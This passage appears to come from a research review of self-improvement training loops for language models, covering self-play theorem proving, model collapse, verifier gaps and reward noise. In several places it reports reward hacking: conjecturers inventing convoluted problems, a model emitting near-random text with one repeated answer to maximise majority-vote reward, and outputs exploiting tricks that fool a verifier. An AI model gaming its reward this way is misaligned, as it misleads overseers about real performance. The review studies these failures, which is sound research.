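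A conjecturer can also make statements harder by making them messier. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for about 200 rounds on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. Without a safeguard, over 80% of the invented problems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", often long and convoluted. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but did not help the prover solve the original ones.

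Their safeguard is a third role, the Guide, a copy of the starting model that does not learn during self-play. It scores each invented problem on how relevant it is to a particular unsolved problem and how cleanly it is written. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

reward = difficulty score × Guide score

The difficulty score is zero if the prover never solves the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. The scores are multiplied, so a hard but irrelevant problem gets a low total score.

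With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original problems. A curve fitted to the results levels off 7% higher than the one for the best version of reinforcement learning alone. The estimated ceiling is an extrapolation, but it moved by only about 1.1% when Bailey and colleagues left out parts of the data. They also report that their 7-billion-parameter prover solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the small model had trained on those problems, generating 6.3 million proofs in the process, while the large one had four attempts at each problem.

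The Guide is a language model acting as a judge, so it adds an unreliable verifier to a loop that otherwise depends on Lean. Its standards also came partly from Bailey and colleagues, who read the invented problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

### When can self-play keep growing?

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer could go on improving indefinitely. They treat all theorems as an infinite network. Two theorems are neighbours if every prover of the kind being studied has nearly the same success rate on both. In the simplest version, the conjecturer moves from the current training theorems to randomly chosen neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems it reaches. There are five assumptions:

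- Two concern learning. A prover trained on a sample of theorems and their proofs can then prove nearly all theorems drawn from the same source, each with a success rate of at least some fixed p.
- Two concern access to the network. The conjecturer must be able to find a theorem's neighbours efficiently.
- The last concerns the network's shape. There must be a number κ such that every finite set of theorems A satisfies κ·|∂A| ≥ deg(A). Here |∂A| is the number of links from A to theorems outside it, and deg(A) is the number of links at each theorem in A, added up.

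If all five hold and the training error is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Two simple networks show what the last assumption requires. Suppose the theorems form an endless chain, each with two neighbours. The n theorems in a stretch of the chain have two links each, 2n in total, but only two of these lead out of the stretch, so no fixed κ works for every n. The prover can advance only at the two ends. Suppose instead that each theorem has three neighbours and the links form a tree whose branches never rejoin. A connected group of n theorems then has 3n links, counted the same way, and n + 2 of them lead out, so κ = 3 is enough. The prover can reach more new theorems as the number it knows grows. With κ = 3, the training error must stay below 1/18, or about 5.6%.

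The result doesn't establish that real mathematics is connected in this way. If a difficult field is linked to the rest only through a few theorems, as in the chain, a conjecturer that takes small random steps could take a very long time to reach it. The definition of neighbours is also strict, since two theorems must be about equally hard for every prover in the class. STP has no list of such neighbours and relies on a language model to write statements that are close enough.

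Exponential growth might also be worth little, because a prover could keep adding theorems by working through ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore propose counting every theorem within a few steps of one that the prover knows. In their example, two provers know six theorems each, but the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters has far more within reach than the one whose theorems all come from a single cluster. They also propose a conjecturer that favours sets of neighbours from which random steps spread out widely, instead of choosing neighbours at random.

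### Practising on variants of one problem

Someone who wants to prove a particular theorem can avoid aimless conjectures by building the practice problems around it. AlphaProof does this for problems its ordinary search cannot solve, in a process called test-time reinforcement learning. Given examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, a Gemini model writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants in total.

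A copy of the trained AlphaProof then runs the usual loop on the variants and the original problem together. Once it proves the original, it stops working on that problem and its variants.

Hubert and colleagues compared this extra training with a 12-hour search on one TPU. The solve rate rose from 43.7% to 58.3% on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and from 39.4% to 56.1% on the Putnam problems. But the training used an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, a thousand times as much computing as the search. With 50 TPU-days, the rates were 53.9% and 45.5%. Without a comparison to a search that used similar computing, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from the extra computing.

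AlphaProof ultimately solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

### Which theorems are worth proving?

In test-time training, the system chooses the practice problems, but a person chooses the theorem to prove. A loop meant to develop new mathematics has to choose its own goals, and a proof checker can't distinguish important theorems from dull ones. Hubert and colleagues use "interestingness" for the priority that AlphaProof's matchmaker gives a statement, but this priority reflects only how useful the statement is as practice. They describe mathematical taste as an open research question.

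Researchers have been trying to write down such taste since the 1970s. AM, a program from 1977, used 243 hand-written rules to look for concepts in set theory and number theory. HR, a program from 2000, scored concepts by simple measures such as the number of steps needed to construct them.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write the measure instead. Each candidate measure is a short program that scores mathematical concepts. A separate system runs for 60 seconds, using the scores to decide which concepts to combine or specialise next. The candidate earns a point each time the system rediscovers one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. The language model then writes new candidates based on the best ones so far.

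Starting from basic arithmetic, runs that used the best learned measures rediscovered about 24 ideas on average, compared with 4.4 for random choices and 8.6 for the best of HR's measures, which favours concepts that take few steps to build. The runs with learned measures found ideas such as powers and prime numbers, but the measures also overrated equality, which produced many redundant statements. The systems also had trouble finding the textbook's conjectures. The score counts ideas that people already considered worth putting in a textbook, so it doesn't show that the measures would rate an important new idea highly.

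*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* keeps theorems that are useful as lemmas in later proofs, so it doesn't rely on a textbook. Its system started with only axioms and rules of inference, found tens of thousands of theorems, and proved some problems written by people. A theorem's usefulness is easier to measure than how interesting it is, but it depends on which proofs the system attempts later, so the method still depends on a choice of problems.

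Even in mathematics, then, no verifier checks the choice of problem. So far people have chosen most of the problems, including Navier–Stokes and the other famous questions that AI systems settled in 2026. When a theorem-proving loop chooses badly, it at least still trains on correct proofs. A machine learning research loop would have the same difficulty choosing questions, and would have no proof checker for the answers.

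## What happens when nothing outside the model checks its output?

Without a proof checker, nothing guarantees that the next round's training data is correct. In the simplest such loop, each new model trains on the previous model's unfiltered output.

### Training on everything

Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences and a second model learns only from those. If a rare word appears in one sentence in 1,000 on average, the chance that it appears in none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the second model never sees the word and can't pass it on to a third. If the word happens to appear two or three times, the second model will overuse it. Common words also become more or less frequent by chance, but they take much longer to vanish. Each model learns the previous model's chance changes and adds its own, until eventually every sentence is the same.

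This is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is sampling error, as in the example. The network may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit even when one exists.

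"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small Meta language model. The first generation was trained on Wikipedia text, and each later generation was trained on text produced by the one before. Training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it finds plausible at each point, from 115 to 34. Later generations had higher perplexity than 34, though they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

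Collapse can also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a mathematical analysis from 2024, finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these experiments mostly discard the old data each round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they already have. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. Errors on held-out stories rose every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

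For a simple linear model, they could work out why:

- If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
- If the data is all synthetic but the dataset grows each round, round i adds error proportional to 1/i. The total grows much more slowly but without limit.
- If the data accumulates on top of the original, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the error has a ceiling.

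Keeping the original data limits the damage but does not always prevent it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests on pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. The amount of human data needed is also unsettled. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data prevents collapse, but small fixed shares may not.

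A ceiling on the error only stops the model from getting much worse. To get better, it needs a verifier to pick out its better outputs, and without an outside verifier, the model would have to do this itself.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can improve by selecting its own answers only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a number, the generation-verification gap:

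gap = average quality of the answers after selection − average quality of all the answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts. When it verifies its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 56% of all attempts (32% correct and 24% wrong), and 57% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model copies the accepted answers faithfully, one round of training on them can be expected to raise its accuracy by at most 17 points, from 40% to 57%.

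When answers are simply right or wrong, the gap follows from J, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If p is the share of correct attempts, a little algebra gives:

gap = p × (1 − p) × J ÷ share of attempts accepted

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.17. The gap is positive only if J is positive, meaning that the model can to some extent tell its good answers from its bad ones. As with a proof checker, selection adds nothing on questions that the model always or never gets right.

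Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from several families of models. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every verification method, even though they got some answers right. On trivia questions, no model had much of a gap. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and selection added less than a third of a percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and selection added 17 percentage points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing on Sudoku. A computer program can easily check a completed grid, but a language model has to be fairly capable to do so reliably.

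Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the trivia result in *The Future of Facts*. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, though this gap usually closed as they learned the fact thoroughly. But these models were tested on wrong answers supplied by somebody else, whereas those in Song and colleagues' experiment had to reject their own. A model that writes a false answer will probably also accept it.

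When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating, selecting and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models had become more reliable on average but were finding fewer of the rare correct answers. The two smaller models gained more in the first round than the gap could explain, and the excess came from learning to put answers in the format the test required rather than from better reasoning.

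### Sharpening what the model already contains

A model can improve by training on outputs it selects itself, even though the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that it can't gain information about the world by processing its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as "sharpening", in which training makes the model more likely to give answers that it already rates highly but seldom produces.

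A model can rate an answer highly without producing it. Suppose, for example, that an answer starts with A (60%) or B (40%). After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most probable word at each step starts with A and gives a 6% answer. The best answer by the model's own estimate starts with B, but finding it requires comparing whole answers. Sharpening does this comparison during training so that the model later gives the 36% answer directly.

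Huang and colleagues define sharpening for the case where the model scores answers by their probability. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. That answer need not be correct, so sharpening improves a model only where its most probable answers tend to be right.

Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most probable word at each step. Training on answers selected this way also improved the models on which it was tried.

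The original model also has to produce the favoured answer often enough for training to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 ÷ (probability of the favoured answer). The coefficient is about 3 if the answer has a probability of 36%, and a million if it appears once in a million attempts. They prove that any sharpening method based on ordinary sampling needs a number of samples that, in the worst case, grows in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can sometimes avoid this limit, but only under further mathematical assumptions about the model.

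### Why the gains level off

If the gap drives improvement and improvement closes the gap, the gains should shrink round by round. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, wrote this down as a pair of equations. S is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, V is its uncertainty about the answers it selects, and G = S − V is the gap between them. Lower uncertainty stands for higher ability. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap:

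dS/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time and the other letters are constants, with α larger than β because ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k:

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

In the simplest case, where b is zero and the gap closes completely, the equations give a total improvement (the fall in S) of G₀ × α ÷ (α − β). If the selected answers never improve (β = 0), this equals the initial gap, G₀. If they improve half as fast as the ordinary ones, it is twice the initial gap. The model can therefore end up better than its original verifier, but only by a limited amount.

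Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of self-training. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy on the questions used for training rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for MATH (competition problems) and from 73.4% to 88.5% for GSM8K (school word problems). Replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised accuracy by a further 1.2 points on MATH but only 0.1 on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 91.2% on GSM8K, so its answers could add little there.

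The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because many processes that level off resemble an exponential curve. Sun and colleagues also chose the equations to match the observed behaviour instead of deriving them from how networks learn. More seriously, the equations track uncertainty rather than accuracy. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in these experiments, but a model can also become more certain of wrong answers.

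### Majority vote as the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) pushed self-training far enough for this to happen. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, problems without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training program treated the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer got a reward of 1 and the rest got 0, in otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning.

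Training without an answer key worked well at first. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak on three sets of competition problems kept out of training. With two of the three training sets, that peak was about as high as with real answers. With the third and hardest training set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, the model reached 75% of the final performance achieved with real answers.

After about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. The reward measures only how well the model's answers agree with each other, so always giving the same answer maximizes it.

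*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same failure in a smaller model, which settled on the answer "1". Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

Majority voting is a perfect verifier for problems that the model usually gets right and a harmful one for most of the others. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem give the wrong answer 12, 30% give the right answer 15, and the rest are scattered among other answers. The majority vote picks 12, so it rejects every correct attempt and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, which makes J −0.57. After each update, 12 becomes more common and more likely to win the next vote. On a problem where the most common answer is right, the same rule makes no mistakes and J is 1.

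In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the program skipped the problems on which the majority vote was wrong. This supports the explanation that wrong votes destabilize training, but it isn't a remedy, because identifying those problems requires the real answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, which makes hard problems the riskiest to train on.

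Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the failure:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough.
- They took all the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Wrong votes could then no longer reinforce themselves. Training was much more stable and did about as well as with updated votes, and it needed no answer key.
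- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing these by how strongly the original model agreed with itself worked without an answer key and put off the failure for at least three passes through the data.

Small datasets may also help. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 test problems, the model settled on one answer to each and then stopped changing, without losing accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse. But a small dataset can't help a model whose majority answers are wrong from the start. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a small set of very hard competition problems, and nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100% while its accuracy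 fell to zero.

Even the early gains may not be entirely due to the votes. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which random rewards also improved some models. Such gains would fit the sharpening account, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

### Asking the model to judge its answers

Instead of comparing final answers by vote, a model can read each solution and look for errors. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote up to eight solutions to each question and checked every solution in three ways. In the strictest version, the model made each check five times and a solution had to pass all fifteen. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on the accepted solutions raised its scores on two mathematics competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points. In coding, the same model got worse when trained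 on unfiltered solutions and better when trained on filtered ones.

The filtering used no answer key or stronger model. But people supplied the questions and the instructions for the checks, and Lee and Liang used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Their result comes from one round of selection and training, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would bring more gains.

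In longer training, a model can learn to exploit its own judgement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that, on open-ended writing, standard self-improvement methods stall or collapse within 50 to 250 steps. With a fixed marking scheme, the model learns to score well without writing better. When the paper's method used a sequence of marking schemes, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. This suggests that a model's own judgement can support training for longer than the earlier experiments indicated, at least for qualities that most readers can recognise.

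### Learning to find one's own mistakes

Since the verifier sets the limit, an obvious next step is to train it. This is difficult because a model that misses an error can't write a training example pointing it out. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model can often find the error if it is given a correct solution alongside the faulty one. Their method uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. Both get the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher gets the reference solution. The student writes a critique, and training makes its choice of words more like the teacher's. A separate reward, based on the answer key, teaches the student to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

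A generator then writes a solution, the trained verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy hardly changed. Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on problems that Qwen3-8B solves less than a fifth of the time. On those it solves occasionally, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science problems that it almost never solves, the rate rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

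They also used the verifier to train a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. They trained it to revise its work after receiving feedback. The table shows the share of mathematics problems that each of four versions solved and the outside information each received.

| Training | Outside information | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR alone | Answer key | 23.7% | 30.4% |
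| Revising after its own feedback | Answer key | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Completing half-finished reference solutions | Answer key and reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Revising after the trained verifier's feedback | Answer key and reference solutions (through the verifier) | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement in first attempts comes from practising revision, since the generator gained 6.1 points with its own feedback and 7.5 with the trained verifier's. The trained verifier matters more over many rounds. The second version never uses a reference solution, but training still uses the answer key to decide whether each final revision earns a reward, so it is not pure self-improvement. Wu and Raghunathan also needed the answer key to select problems of the right difficulty. After training, the generator and verifier can work on new problems without a reference solution or an answer key.

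### Grading proofs in ordinary language

An answer key is little help in checking a proof written in ordinary language, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the reasoning needs checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a verifier to check the reasoning without Lean. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

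Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 gets the full reward even if the errors it lists don't exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades for proofs stayed equally accurate.

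The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. If both follow the required format, the reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × assessment score

The generator's assessment of its own proof scores well if it matches the verifier's grade and lists real errors. A worthless proof that the generator describes as worthless earns up to 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect earns 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This rewards the generator for finding and correcting its own mistakes before it finishes.

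As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed newly graded proofs to keep up. For the last two rounds of training, software replaced the human graders. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every critique that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. The software discarded unclear cases.

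The earlier rounds therefore used human grades of proofs and critiques, and the grading in the last two rounds depended on what the model had learned from those grades. Mathematicians found that the automatic grades agreed well with their own judgement. Repeating the grading makes it more reliable only if the verifier has some chance of noticing the error. If each reading catches an error 5% of the time, 64 independent readings will catch it about 96% of the time. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of error, all 64 readings will miss it, and the faulty proof will enter the training data with a perfect grade.

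Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the final model's best proofs from three competitions to find out whether it could be trusted. The model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and for the others the model could usually point out what was wrong with its proofs. Its self-assessment was therefore accurate on these problems, which resemble those the mathematicians had graded for training.

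## How wrong can a verifier be before training makes the model worse?

Outside formal proof, almost any verifier lets some bad outputs into the training data. Two theories appear to conflict on how much harm this does. In one, the verifier only has to do better than chance, and its mistakes just slow training down. In the other, training makes the model match the verifier's criteria, so early gains stall or reverse unless those criteria are correct.

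### Mistakes that only slow training

Rad and colleagues follow p, the share of bad outputs among a model's answers to one problem, during training with GRPO. Good outputs earn J more reward than bad ones on average, and GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In the simplest case, the share of bad outputs changes at this rate:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The last term is largest when half the outputs are bad and almost zero when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. The share of bad outputs falls toward zero if J is positive, changes only through random fluctuations if J is 0, and rises toward one if J is negative. With a J of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but reaches the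 same result.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each solution, and the training program flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

| J | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Problems solved |
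|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance almost eliminated the model's ability to solve these problems. At a J of 0.3, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections because they made σ in the equation larger. At the starting success rate, σ is about 0.44 for the verifier whose only errors are wrong acceptances and 0.19 for the one whose only errors are wrong rejections, so training starts more than twice as fast with the second.

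The experiment supports the reversal at J = 0 better than the claim about where training ends. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier ones still behind, so we can't tell whether those would have caught up. Many developers also add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that a lower J shifts this point towards more bad outputs, so noise does affect where training ends.

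Other experiments with random errors had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In experiments with a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

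The prediction for J = 0 also has an exception. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing behaviors, test problems that had leaked into its earlier training, and the strength of the model. A developer who saw only the rising score could easily conclude that the verifier worked.

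The theory's most important simplification is that every bad output is equally likely to pass. Under that assumption, a positive J also spreads the remaining bad outputs more evenly across the different kinds of mistake, so no single mistake can take over. (Among the good outputs the opposite happens, and the commonest type crowds out the others.)

### Training towards the verifier's belief

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that always gives the same output the same verdict. In the simplest case, a model estimates an average. It starts with an estimate based on a little real data and generates new values around that estimate. The verifier keeps the values within a certain range, and their average becomes the next estimate.

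Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the true average is 10, individual values have a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts any value from 9 to 12. The true average is inside that range, but the midpoint is 10.5. If the model's first estimate of the average is 9.2 and it generates a very large number of values each round, its estimates change as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
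|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9.20 | 9.86 | 10.16 | 10.31 | 10.40 | 10.50 |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first round removes most of the error, but later rounds bring much of it back. In this case the final estimate is still better than the starting estimate, but a model that had started at 10.1 would have ended up worse than it began.

Yi and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, where the model estimates a whole set of coefficients. They split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

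- Synthetic variance is the luck of the draw in the generated data. It shrinks as the model generates more.
- Verification variance is the luck of the draw in the original real data, which the first model inherited. Filtering reduces it by removing generated values that the verifier considers implausible.
- Verification bias is the pull towards the centre of what the verifier accepts. It is zero if that centre is the truth.

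Retraining helps when filtering removes more variance than it adds bias. If the verifier accepts values within one standard deviation of the truth, each round multiplies a small error by about 0.29. Over many rounds the original data matters less, and with enough generated data the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's range. The width of the range affects only how fast it converges. If the range has an upper limit but no lower one, it has no centre, and the estimate drifts down indefinitely.

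Filtering can work poorly even when the verifier is unbiased. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) give the verifier the true answers and let it accept any generated response within a fixed distance of them. When they retrained only some of the model's coefficients, stricter filtering first reduced the prediction error and then increased it, partly because too few responses passed. When they retrained all the coefficients over many rounds, the initial error shrank by a constant factor per round only if the accepted distance was small compared with the random variation in the responses. With a looser limit, nearly every response passes, so the verifier adds little information.

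Yi and colleagues also tried retraining on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real examples and a verifier on up to 60,000, then kept the 10% of generated images for each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. Over 40 rounds, the best version reached a score of 21.17 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Retraining without a filter made the images much worse. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving early or got worse.

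The verifier's bias showed up in a second measure, which tests how well the generator accounts for real images it was not trained on, including unusual ones. Lower is again better. The score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened to about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile, the images kept getting sharper because the verifier favored realistic digits, but they became less varied because it disproportionately rejected the kinds that were harder to generate.

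In one experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters summarized news articles from a training set, and a filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's score rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while a version without filtering showed no clear gain. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the final test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so it would not reveal whether that score is a biased measure of summary quality.

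The proof assumes that a single correct set of coefficients exists, that the model can represent it, and that the verifier never changes. It also assumes that each round trains only on the newest accepted data. A loop that kept its real data would probably stay closer to the correct coefficients.

### Random and systematic errors

The two theories differ mainly in the kind of error they allow. Errors are random if the verifier is as likely to accept one bad output as another, and as likely to reject one good output as another. They are systematic if they depend on what the output contains, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

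The following example is in neither paper and uses made-up numbers to show the difference. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are good, and the verifier accepts 80% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones, so J is 0.75. Suppose also that after each round, the retrained model reproduces exactly the mix of good and bad outputs that the verifier accepted.

If 500 of a model's 10,000 outputs are good, a verifier that accepts 80% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones keeps 400 good and 475 bad, so 46% of the training data is good. If the verifier's errors are random, these acceptance rates stay the same in later rounds. The ratio of good to bad outputs then grows 16-fold each round (0.8 ÷ 0.05), and bad outputs soon become rare.

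Now suppose that those 475 bad outputs all used one trick that always fools the verifier, and that the verifier rejects every other kind of bad output. The first round is identical, but the retrained model no longer produces the kinds of bad output that the verifier rejects, so all its remaining bad outputs use the trick. From then on, the verifier accepts every bad output and still rejects a fifth of the good ones, so J drops from 0.75 to −0.2.

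| Good share of accepted data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 46% | 93% | 99.5% |
| One type of bad output always passes | 46% | 40% | 35% |

By round 14, the good share is below the original 5%, so the loop has made the model worse. A rarer trick only delays the decline. If it accounts for one bad output in 1,000, the good share reaches 98% after the first round and falls to about a third by round 21. Wrong rejections can also be systematic. If the verifier always rejects one type of good output and accepts the rest, the model stops producing the rejected type, J settles at 0, and the good share stays at 46%.

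Rad and colleagues' rule about the sign of J holds in every round of this example. They also point out that the two acceptance rates may change during training. Their reassuring conclusion about the final outcome holds only if J stays positive, and systematic errors can push it below 0. Yi and colleagues' verifier makes such errors. It accepts a value of 11.9 every time, even when the true average is 10, so the model learns those errors along with everything else the verifier accepts.

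Part of the example is exaggerated, because a real model doesn't copy the accepted mix exactly, and a rare trick may never come up in a few attempts at each problem.

### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error on two small language models, which they trained to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could plant errors in the verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout training. In their setup, training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

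| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower rise, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stalls at a lower level |
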